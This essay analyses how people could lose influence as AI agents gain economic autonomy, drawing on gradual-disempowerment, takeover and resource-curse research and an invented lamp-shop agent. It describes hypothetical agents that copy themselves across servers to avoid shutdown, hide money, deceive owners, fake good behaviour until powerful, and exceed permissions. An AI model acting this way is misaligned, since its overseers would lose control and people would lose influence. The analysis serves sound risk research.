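# How people could lose influence over history as AI agents gain economic autonomy, and the main objections

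## What economic autonomy and human influence mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as writing code, sending messages or spending money. Economic autonomy is the degree to which an agent can earn, hold, spend and invest without a person approving each step or owning the result. Some researchers worry that as this autonomy grows, people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through a long series of ordinary decisions, each replacing a person with an AI system. They argue that this could happen without any machine rebelling. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the usual name for the idea, gradual disempowerment, in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, places it in a new class of AI risks that build up gradually, in contrast to older accounts of a sudden loss of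 control.

Part of the disagreement over this worry is about words. "Autonomy", "ownership" and "power" each have several meanings, and people can easily prove something about one meaning and then draw a conclusion about another.

### One shop, four stages

Take an invented case. Ines owns an online shop that sells bicycle lamps, and she puts an AI agent to work in it.

At stage one, the agent buys what she tells it to buy. She asks for 200 lamps at no more than $9 each, and the agent compares suppliers, places the order and reports back. This saves her an afternoon, but she still decides whether to spend the money and takes any profit or loss on the lamps.

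At stage two, Ines gives the agent a budget of $20,000 a month. It now picks the stock, sets prices, buys advertising and grants refunds, while she approves only the total and reads a summary on the first of the month. The agent makes the day-to-day decisions, but Ines is still what economists call the residual claimant, the person who keeps what is left after costs and bears any loss. Under current law, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes it, AI systems are property, other parties can back out of a bargain with one without penalty, and the owner may take whatever it earns. An owner could even promise the system a share of the proceeds and then break the promise.

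At stage three, the agent keeps its profit and can go bankrupt. If the shop clears $3,000 in a good month, the money goes into an account in the agent's own name. The agent can spend it on more stock or a second shop, and Ines has no claim to it. If the agent misjudges winter demand and cannot pay its suppliers, the suppliers lose whatever its assets do not cover, and the business ends.

For any of this to work, the agent needs private-law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein explain that contract rights depend on the other two. A contract is of little use to an agent if anyone may confiscate its payment, and if people may destroy the agent whenever they like, their offers to it amount to threats. Companies already hold these rights almost everywhere, and people can accept this without thinking companies are conscious. Unlike an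 ordinary company, though, the stage-three agent has no shareholders with a claim on its profits.

At stage four the agent also pays for its own computing, and no person can lawfully or practically stop it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent would earn money online, for instance by designing posters, use the proceeds to pay its running costs, and copy itself onto other cloud platforms to persist. In the paper's illustration, the agent earns $5 and spends 75 cents on running costs.

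An agent that pays its own bills can still be stopped. A court could order the hosting company, or the agent's owner if it has one, to switch it off. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers what happens when an agent is "untethered", meaning that nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. This can happen in fairly ordinary ways, such as when the creator dies, lives in a country beyond the reach of the courts, or hides behind a shell company with nothing to pay a claim. An agent can also start other agents, which start others, until the link to the original creator means very little.

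Even then the agent needs computing power, and Pearson points out that people sell it through channels the authorities can monitor. If enough providers refused to serve unregistered agents, the lamp-seller would have trouble running at all. An agent fully reaches stage four only when it is secure both legally and in practice. If an agent has full legal protection but runs on a single known server, someone could still stop it by cutting a cable, even if that is a crime. An agent with copies on forty servers in a dozen countries may be impossible to stop in practice but still have no legal right to exist.

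An agent does not have to go through the stages in order. One that escaped at stage two with the shop's passwords could become very hard to stop, even if it never legally owned any money.

### Three senses of "owning the consequences"

When the lamp-seller keeps its profit and can go broke, it is natural to say that it owns the consequences of what it does. This could mean that it keeps the gains and bears the losses, that it is legally liable, so a court can make it answer for debts and damage, or that it is morally responsible, so it deserves the blame when something goes wrong. Any one of these can be true of an agent without the others.

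Argentina's government has proposed a bill that separates the economic sense from the legal sense. It would create companies run by AI agents or robots that can sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that a human would still be liable for the debts. Such a company could accumulate earnings that belong to no shareholder, but it would be only partly a residual claimant, since someone else would bear the worst of the losses.

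The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the plan, arguing that an AI has neither money to lose nor a body to imprison. Argentina's Office of the President's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) replied that a legal framework for AI-run companies seems a necessary feature of the future, and noted that Harari had once praised limited liability as a great invention. Harari's point about money has less force at stage three, where the agent does have money to lose, though only a limited amount.

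An agent can bear liability without keeping the gains. In stage two, for example, a law could make Ines's agent the defendant when its lamps catch fire, with a $10,000 deposit to pay the victims, while Ines still takes the profit. Pearson examines capital requirements for untethered agents and draws on a problem that Steven Shavell formalised decades ago, which is that liability deters only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. A $10 million judgment would therefore deter an agent with $10,000 no more than a $10,000 judgment would.

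It may also be unclear what the court is punishing. Pearson describes an agent as a loop of code that calls a language model, and the same loop can call different models with different memories. If Ines replaced the model on Tuesday and the court fined the account on Wednesday, the account would be the same, but whatever chose the faulty lamps would be gone. Pearson treats this as a problem for penalties, but it seems just as much a problem for profits. Saying that an agent "keeps" its earnings may only mean that an account persists and that whatever currently runs under the agent's name controls it.

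Moral responsibility is separate from both earning money and being legally liable. On a common view, a party deserves blame only if it understood what it was doing and could have done otherwise. A shop assistant who knowingly sells dangerous lamps on the boss's orders has done wrong, even though the assistant keeps none of the profit and the boss may pay the damages. An AI system that met the same conditions would be open to blame even at stage one, with no money and no standing in court. A stage-three agent, by contrast, might earn millions and lose lawsuits without meeting those conditions, and it would then deserve no blame.

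It is hard to tell whether any AI system meets those conditions, but the economic argument does not depend on the answer. Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on human safety, and the systems they have in mind need not be conscious. Economic autonomy is the kind that matters for human influence, because an agent that keeps its earnings can act again without asking anyone.

### Power, influence and disempowerment

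Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows Joseph Carlsmith's rough definition of power as the kind of thing that helps many different agents reach many different aims. Money is the obvious example. The lamp-seller's $3,000 would be just as useful to an agent trying to find prime numbers or to a person trying to get elected.

Bales shows that the argument that people must lose power if AI systems gain it confuses two kinds of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. When somebody holds it illegitimately, somebody else loses by definition. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and the patients gain power-to as well. Carlsmith's definition is about power-to, so the wealth of AI agents does not by itself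 imply any human loss.

An AI agent's gain can still cause a person to lose influence. If the lamp-seller outbids Ines for the last warehouse in town, she is in a weaker position than before, even though nobody has coerced her. How often cases resemble the warehouse rather than the cancer cure is an empirical question.

Bales then separates three ways in which people could lose power. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation, which is closest to what the gradual-disempowerment writers fear. Human influence is therefore people's power to change the direction of the economy, the state and culture. This power must be real, unlike the British King's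 power over taxes, which are collected in his name at rates he does not set.

People can live well and still have very little influence over what happens. Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. Some would deny that this counts as disempowerment, and Bales leaves the question partly open because whether the word applies depends partly on how bad the outcome is.

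Humanity's influence is also not the same as most people's influence. If one human dictator ran the world through obedient machines, almost everyone else could lose influence, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be choosing. This distinction is important in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that the most convincing versions of the worry that people will lose influence either rely on misalignment (AI systems that do not pursue what the people they answer to want) or end with power in the hands of a few people.

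A loss of power can be relative or absolute. Suppose people own all the world's wealth, 100 units, and some decades later total wealth is 5,000 units and people own 500. They are five times richer, but they have suffered a relative loss because their share has fallen from 100 to 10 per cent. The loss becomes absolute when people can no longer protect even their basic interests, for example because AI agents have bid up the price of electricity so far that a pensioner can't afford to heat a flat.

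The standard historical example is Europe's landed aristocracy. *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* describes how the aristocracy went from the dominant force in society to a minor one over one or two centuries of industrial revolution, peacefully in many countries. A commenter objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles and leaves out the much larger landowning class that disappeared. The first commenter may well be right about the surviving families, but that would show only that they kept their wealth while losing their relative position in society.

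Finally, a loss of influence can be reversible or permanent. It is permanent, roughly, when people no longer have the means to recover what they gave up. For example, if a city lets agents plan its bus routes and dislikes the result, it can hire planners again next year. But it may be unable to take back control if by then the agents own the depots and hold the contracts, and nobody remembers how to draw up a timetable.

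These definitions leave open whether losing influence is bad. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Another commenter on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad, because sophisticated AI agents might deserve a share in the future just as human children do. The commenter concedes that this view is very unpopular.

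### The main positions

Some people expect gradual disempowerment, in which human influence erodes as AI systems replace people in work, government and culture, without a coordinated seizure of power. Others expect a takeover, in which AI systems seize power by force or deception. One objection, raised in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and elsewhere, is that some people will still own the assets and governments can tax whatever the agents earn. Salib and Goldstein propose giving highly capable AI systems private-law rights, arguing that both sides would then gain more from trade than from attacking each other. Some also expect societies to notice a slow loss of influence and resist it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is similarly optimistic, provided the AI systems people turn to for help are not severely misaligned.

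## The argument that influence is lost without any revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems improve step by step, and firms, governments and audiences adopt them because they do the work better or more cheaply than people. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to permanently lose any real say over the economy, the state and culture.

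Their work is an argument and reports no experiments. A version titled *Position* appeared in 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In October 2026, CBS News covered the idea for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims. Historians and economists can check the claims about how societies work now, but nobody can yet check the ones that predict what AI will do to those societies.

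1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape everyone's future. At present they broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. (Empirical.)
2. These systems serve people for two reasons: people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought. (Empirical, but hard to test.)
3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, people will find it harder to steer them, and the results may drift away from what people want. (Prediction.)
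4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people do. (The existing bad rewards are an empirical matter; the effect of AI is a prediction.)
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. (Empirical as to the links; a prediction as to which way they will push.)
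6. If these systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command meaningful resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. (Prediction.)

The whole argument also depends on machines outcompeting people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship, a premise that appears elsewhere in the paper but not in the list. The premise has to cover almost every role because if AI systems did nine tenths of all jobs superbly and the last tenth badly, employers would compete for people to do that last tenth, and those people could still threaten to stop working.

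The final prediction, that people lose nearly all their influence, is also much stronger than the others because it requires that nothing halt institutions' drift away from what people want. The drift could instead stop partway, leaving people with less influence than before but far from helpless.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems. In their sense, an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Part of this alignment is explicit, as when voters remove a bad government. The rest is implicit and arises because firms and states need people's work, taxes, spending and consent, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

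Suppose a government has a budget of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If half the country stops working, the government loses 40 per cent of its income and has to negotiate. Thirty years later the budget is 500, and 475 of it comes from taxes on AI-run companies. The same strike now costs the government 12.5, or 2.5 per cent of its income. The strikers have very little left to bargain with, even though public services might be better than ever and the laws on strikes and elections might be unchanged.

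Governments have treated people terribly even while depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, mentioning confiscation, the loss of human rights and genocide. They reply that systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, so dependence still set a limit, which automation could remove.

But dependence can also motivate cruelty. Plantation owners enslaved people precisely because they needed labour. Workers seem to be safe when they can withhold something that others need, and enslaved people mostly could not. Many societies also look after people whom nobody needs economically, such as pensioners with advanced dementia. A defender of the argument could answer that these pensioners have relatives who vote and pay taxes, so the state still has somebody to please. That may be right, but no society has ever run without human labour, so nobody can separate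 the effect of need from the effect of compassion or law. The paper also says that people find the importance of implicit alignment hard to recognise because they have never seen its absence. That is a reason to doubt its strongest claim, that institutions have stayed aligned *only* because they needed people. The claim that need has been one strong reason among several is much easier to defend.

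Institutions can also drift because they pursue the wrong targets, as Christiano (2019) had already argued in *What failure looks like*. He observed that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can soon learn what lowers the number of reported crimes, but learning what prevents crime is much harder, and the force can also lower the number by discouraging victims from coming forward. Christiano expected AI to widen this gap between improving the figure and achieving the goal, because institutions could use it to search through a huge number of strategies for whatever improves the figure. People would correct the targets for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to judge the corrections.

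Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In its early years it would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and people really would be getting richer. Everyone might never agree at any one moment that things had gone wrong. He also described a more violent ending, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until some crisis makes recovery impossible.

Christiano described what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even success at this would not be enough to preserve human influence. An obedient system can still replace a worker, and a firm that uses only obedient systems can still profit by doing without people.

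### The economy

People influence the economy by working, by buying things and by deciding where to invest.

Workers have influence over an employer because they can threaten to leave. Suppose Ines, the owner of the lamp shop, pays a bookkeeper $3,000 a month, and an agent could do the same books for $200. The bookkeeper can still threaten to quit, but Ines has no reason to give in. Earlier machines weakened this threat in particular jobs, but workers kept their influence because those who were displaced moved into work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that new technology has usually made people better off overall. They expect a different result this time because AI could compete for almost every role, including those that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

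Buyers influence firms by choosing what to buy. A bakery that ignores its customers closes, however efficient it is. But most households depend on wages for the money they spend. If wages shrank, companies, governments and wealthy owners would account for a larger share of spending, and firms would choose their products and prices with those buyers in mind. People who live on dividends or state payments would still have money to spend, though how far this would protect them is disputed.

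Investment determines what an economy will be able to make in ten years' time, and at present savers, bankers and managers direct it. They could lose this control by delegating decisions to AI. A fund manager who overrules her AI adviser and then does worse than her rivals will overrule it less often, and after some years she may no longer be able to tell good advice from bad. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. Their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded, even though their wealth is only on paper and gives them no effective control over resources.

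Managers who saw this coming might still feel unable to hold back. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) explains this through processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant and one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In business, the process is competition to produce more. A company that keeps its human managers falls behind one that replaces them with software, so persuading a single company to refrain achieves very little. Critch describes one scenario in which management software arrives first and another in which coding software does, and the outcome is the same in both.

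However, governments sometimes override competitive pressure. Many countries banned child labour even though it lowered factories' wage bills. But such a ban needs a government that answers to people and can enforce it.

### Culture

People shape culture by making it, choosing what to pass on and arguing about it with each other. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI systems could displace them from all three roles. If a system can write songs cheaply and fit each one to a single listener's taste, human songwriters will lose listeners and income. Recommendation software already selects much of what reaches people, so readers and editors have less influence over which ideas spread. Finally, people work out what they value by talking to others, and some now do this with AI companions, tutors and debating partners. Sahoo considers this last change the most profound because it cuts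 the connection between culture and human experience.

Culture has also had a natural limit, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear when their communities fall apart. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises much of the argument but accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If the followers of a creed stopped growing food because of their beliefs, they would starve and the creed would soon die out. But if machines grew the food, wrote the sermons and found the converts, the creed could last as long as the machines did.

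Sahoo adds that cultural loss makes itself hard to notice. People who cannot find work know that something is wrong. But people judge their culture by preferences that culture gave them, so if AI systems slowly changed those preferences, it would feel like an ordinary change of taste. This argument probably contains some truth, but it is also very hard to refute, because if contentment can be a symptom of the problem, it is unclear what evidence could count against it.

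The main example in *Memetic Capture* is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users coaxed it out, and within weeks their conversations appeared in news articles and social media posts, which could then become training data for later models. Researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models into behaving like Sydney. This is decent evidence that AI output can feed back into AI training and spread a pattern that no developer chose. It is a poor example of a loss that conceals itself, since people noticed Sydney almost immediately and wrote about it at length. Sahoo also treats it as established that recommendation software has shifted election results, but cites only one source for this, from 2014.

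### The state

Governments need money, force and administration, and they have had to get all of these from people.

When governments try to raise taxes, citizens often demand more control over how officials spend the money. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs thousands of people to clear protesters from the squares and guard the ministries. If the president had automated forces, a handful of loyal technicians might be enough. Civil servants can resist more quietly by resigning, delaying or talking to a newspaper. An AI agent that processed benefit claims would normally do none of this, unless its developers had built it to refuse unlawful instructions.

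Christiano describes nearly the opposite danger. As armies and government offices become more automated, leaders may find that they have formal authority but no actual control. A general might issue an order that the machines do not carry out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines. When even the leaders' orders are not carried out, humanity as a whole is disenfranchised in Bales's sense, not just ordinary citizens.

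People might keep the right to vote whether or not the machines obeyed the people's leaders. But an election works only if someone counts the ballots honestly and the loser leaves office. Losers leave partly because soldiers and officials would not obey a president who stayed on. Perhaps habit, law and conviction would keep elections meaningful without the threat of disobedience. Countries that live on oil income offer some evidence on this.

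### What happens in states that live on oil

A rentier state has a government that gets much of its money from a source other than its citizens' taxes, typically from selling a natural resource abroad. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) quotes one definition in which only a few people generate the wealth, while the majority merely distribute or use it. An economy in which AI systems did most of the work would look rather similar. Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the harm that resource wealth can do to a country's economy, society or politics.

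Ross finds the evidence strongest for petroleum, which seems to keep authoritarian governments in power, increase certain kinds of corruption and, in low- and middle-income countries, help set off civil wars. Among countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960, or in their first year of independence if that came later, he found that those with more oil income were less likely to become democracies. None with a high oil and gas income had successfully democratized by the time he wrote. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

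The usual explanation is close to the idea of implicit alignment. A government with ample oil money can keep taxes low and spend freely, so it can buy off challengers and fewer people demand accountability. Ross describes a field experiment by Paler in Indonesia's Blora district that tested part of this explanation. A treatment about taxation led people to monitor their officials more, but one about windfall income did not. In Brazil, Brollo and colleagues found that when a town's windfall-like federal transfers rose by 10 per cent, the corruption uncovered by random audits rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Comparisons between countries also give the explanation some support, but Ross calls those correlations somewhat fragile, possibly because so much of the data is missing or wrong.

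In a 2011 paper, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that resource extraction does not make democracy less likely. When they compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or reversed. Ross and Andersen replied that the harm began only around the late 1970s, after governments in developing countries had nationalised their oil industries and could keep the money that foreign companies used to take. They found the harm in Haber and Menaldo's own data and models once they let the effect of oil differ before and after 1980. The reply is fairly convincing, but it means that oil income harms democracy only under certain conditions.

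There are well-known exceptions as well. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists Norway, Canada and Denmark as major oil producers that remain stable liberal democracies. It also cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. According to Ross, Dunning argues that wealthy people in very unequal countries fear that voters will take their property, and that oil revenue calms this fear by giving the government another source of money. Income from AI might conceivably calm the rich in the same way.

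The research offers much stronger evidence that oil keeps autocracies in place than that it destroys democracies. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes established democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find it can help bring down poor ones. The comparison with oil therefore gives reasonable support to the prediction that income from AI would help today's autocracies survive, but much weaker support to the prediction that it would end democracy in a country like Norway.

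But Norway's exception may not apply to AI either. Norway was already a working democracy when it found oil. Oil replaces tax revenue, but Norway's government still depends on its citizens in most other ways, including as nurses, soldiers and engineers. AI that outperformed people at nearly all work would replace these workers too, which has not happened in any oil state.

Who received the money would also matter. One study in Ross's review compared five oil-rich countries of the former Soviet Union and concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. Governments tended to build stronger tax systems where private companies dominated. A country with private AI companies might follow the second pattern, provided its government was strong enough to tax them.

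Ross cites a finding that autocracies with a lot of non-tax income spend more on social programmes. Their citizens may live fairly comfortably with very little say in how they are governed. This fits a relative loss of influence better than the absolute loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear will eventually happen.

### How a loss in one area speeds up the others

Suppose a country's law allows only humans to drive lorries. Haulage companies would save a lot of money without it, so they fund candidates who promise to repeal it and pay for advertisements about accidents that tired drivers cause. Once the law is repealed, the companies have more money for the next campaign, while the drivers' union has fewer members and a smaller strike fund. Nobody involved wants to disempower humanity, and the advertisements may even be accurate.

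Kulveit and colleagues think each of the three areas would put this kind of pressure on the other two. Economic power buys influence over policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy and opinion then bring more economic power. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over what their citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Sahoo argues that the spiral starts with culture, because values guide how people govern everything else. Judging by the example of the lorry drivers, it could just as easily start with money.

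The same links could in principle protect people. Voters who still control the state could tax automated companies, pay everyone an income and support human journalists, and a well-informed public could keep voting for these policies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the two sides are unequal, because companies make money by replacing people and can spend some of it on changing laws and attitudes so that they can replace more. People who resist have shrinking resources, and decision-makers who refuse to automate eventually lose their place to others who accept it.

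This answer is convincing for a late stage, when automated companies already receive most of the income, but less so for an early one, when people still hold nearly all the jobs in government, earn most of the wages and cast every vote. At that early stage, people trying to protect human influence have the advantage, and good laws could reinforce good institutions for a long time. Companies' interests also differ. A firm that sells family holidays, for example, loses customers when families lose their wages. Much therefore depends on whether people would act early enough, which is disputed.

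Competition between countries makes early action harder. In one version of Critch's story, some countries regulate automated companies loosely and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or become less significant. Christiano similarly expects that a state that slowed down sharply would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

He also argued that acting late would probably fail. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he imagined that people had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could clearly stop them if they tried to take the work back. If the AI systems are counted as people, he said, almost everybody doing anything in the world would oppose the change.

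### What changes when agents keep their earnings

Workers, taxpayers and soldiers would lose their leverage even if human shareholders owned every automated company, so the argument so far does not require AI agents to own anything. Agents that kept their own earnings would add demand and investment that no person controls.

While Ines owns the lamp shop, she decides what to do with the $3,000 it clears in a good month. She might spend it on a holiday or her son's school fees, which pushes the economy very slightly towards providing holidays and schools. Once the agent keeps the money, it has no use for either. It may buy computing time and advertising instead, perhaps from other agents, and suppliers will respond to its orders as they would to hers. One such shop makes no difference to where an economy is heading, but a million would bring $3 billion a month to the markets for electricity,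 chips and warehouse space, and people would have to bid against the agents.

The agent's investments would matter more over time. Ines has to live on part of her profit, and when she retires or dies, somebody else will decide what the shop is for. The agent could put everything it earns into more shops, with no heir or shareholder to change the plan. If the agent owns itself, there is also no human owner whom neighbours could shame or a court could order to stop, or who might have a change of heart.

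In Critch's story of a "production web", companies first adopt software that helps managers, then find that it can do nearly all of the managers' work. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Goods stay cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition law is mostly concerned with harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic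 needs and cannot shut them down. Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier name for such a network, the "ascended economy".

The companies in this story still have human board members, who are worried and overwhelmed and cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Their ownership gives them no control, so the story could happen without agents owning property. It would happen more easily if agents legally owned themselves, because nobody would then have even a formal right to object.

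The least secure part of Critch's scenario is the ending, in which the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines do not. Every government would have to fail to protect these resources for a long time while the damage was plain to see. In one version, governments consider shutting the companies down but find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

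Critch suggests that developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, or that societies could reduce the competitive pressure itself. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, while Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. If agents keep their earnings, the state could tax the lamp-seller's $3,000 just as it taxes Ines's profit, and give the money to people to spend. This would restore some human demand for as long as people controlled the state. But the state would then depend on the agents for its revenue, much as oil states depend on oil, and the agents could threaten to move abroad.

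## Is robot takeover the right way to describe the danger?

AI agents could seize a great deal of power through bank accounts and computer networks without bodies, so the word "robot" adds little. Some researchers think "takeover" is the right description even if people hand over jobs and decisions one at a time, because they doubt that people would lose control for good unless some AI systems were trying to keep it. Others think the description leads people to watch for the wrong thing.

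### The case for the takeover description

Suppose Ines lets her agent run the lamp shop for ten years and then wants the shop back. If the agent has no interest in keeping its position, she changes the passwords and hires a manager. Sales may suffer while the manager learns the trade, but the agent doesn't try to stop her. An agent that wanted to stay in charge might have copied itself to other servers, hidden some of the money and told her every year that no human could do the job.

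Defenders of the takeover description apply the same reasoning to whole societies. Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, said in the discussion beneath it that he did not see why people could never coordinate to regain control if the AI systems weren't seeking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Davidson's doubt is about the second condition, which power-seeking agents could bring about on purpose because people who might regain control would threaten their plans.

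The usual reason for expecting agents to seek power is that money, computing and continued operation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Loss of control*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses this idea to argue that people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, that such systems may try to disempower humanity and could succeed, and that people might build them despite the risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several similar arguments, including one by Dung that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. One of Dung's premises is that developers will build misaligned systems because alignment is an extremely difficult technical problem.

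Such systems might also be hard to catch. At present human evaluators look for bad behaviour and penalise it during training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that this stops working once systems do things that evaluators cannot understand, and that a clever misaligned system could fake good behaviour until it had gained power. In 2026 developers reported that their agents sometimes exceeded their permissions, though an agent can do this simply to finish a task, without planning to seize power.

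History partly supports describing the danger as a takeover. In the discussion under Davidson's post, Jan Kulveit cited the British King, whose formal powers are now mostly empty, and a commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI, after which British kings gave up their remaining powers more peacefully. The commenter concluded that the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the peaceful surrender of others. The landed aristocracy is a counterexample, since in many countries it lost its position without a fight.

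The weakest assumption in the takeover description is that people can always take back control from agents that do not resist. Suppose AI agents have diagnosed every patient in a country for thirty years and the medical schools have closed. The agents would step aside if asked, but patients would die, so no government would ask. But willing agents could also train new doctors, and the country could rebuild its medical profession within a generation. The loss becomes permanent only if those who try to reverse it keep suffering for it, for example because rival countries gain an advantage whenever one slows down.

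### What has to be true for a takeover to disempower people

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power, and asks what else would have to be true for people to lose theirs. He considers in turn the three losses described earlier: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to avoid being switched off. Bales argues that such systems would have to be in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human interference. There may never be a system in this zone, because any system able to overpower humanity might already have nothing to gain from doing so.

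For AI agents to gain from a takeover, force must also work better than trade. War is expensive even for the winner, and people under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with others. An agent might therefore do better to hire people than to threaten them. Salib and Goldstein model this choice formally in their case for AI rights. Bales adds that peaceful trade can still create power over others, as critics of China's Belt and Road lending programme allege. But "takeover" would be an odd word for power that AI systems gained by being good customers and employers.

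AI systems could also disempower people without controlling them, by using up resources that people need. The breadth of the systems' goals matters here. A share-trading system with a narrow goal might aim to advise on a single trade within the next minute, while one with a broad goal might aim to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means. Bales finds radical losses of human power much more plausible if some systems have broad goals, because only then would they have a reason to take nearly everything or to steer the whole of civilisation. Systems with modest goals could still have some power over people, but would have little reason to stop them from living well or governing themselves.

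Bales lists ten claims that bear on radical disempowerment, including that humans will be unable to control AI systems' goals adequately and that humans will voluntarily give these systems substantial power. Not all ten have to be true. He thinks the case is relatively strong if one accepts the assumptions of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most worried about takeover, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. In a 2023 review quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that power-seeking AI systems are a major threat to humanity's survival or that they are no threat at all.

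These doubts about takeover do not apply to gradual disempowerment. Bales considers only cases in which AI systems actively seize power. In his footnotes, he allows that many systems with modest goals might together deprive people of resources, much as locusts strip a field, or disenfranchise them without any system aiming to do so. He sets this possibility aside because it would need its own paper. A million self-owning lamp-sellers would be an example.

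Agents with economic autonomy might also acquire broad goals more easily than other systems. Takeover arguments often have to explain how a dangerous goal could emerge by accident in training, but a business would try to earn more money without limit even if no such accident occurred. Davidson, who is sceptical of most of the gradual argument, briefly considers companies that consist only of AI systems and can own property and lobby the state. He thinks training such systems to make money would create a bad incentive, and he would want a human to ultimately own the company unless there were strong evidence that the systems were deeply aligned.

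### Whether a gradual loss requires misalignment

Davidson mainly argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or end with a few people holding power. He agrees that ordinary market pressure could lead a state to neglect citizens whose work nobody needs, without anyone plotting it. He doubts that the people at the top would lose their power as well.

On his account, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose everything. They are few enough to negotiate, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish a rival who breaks an agreement. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their machines competed, then control whatever the machines had won. He also expects human owners to keep collecting most of the income. He guesses that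 everyone losing power even though researchers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He calls the post "very rough" and gives no calculation for this figure.

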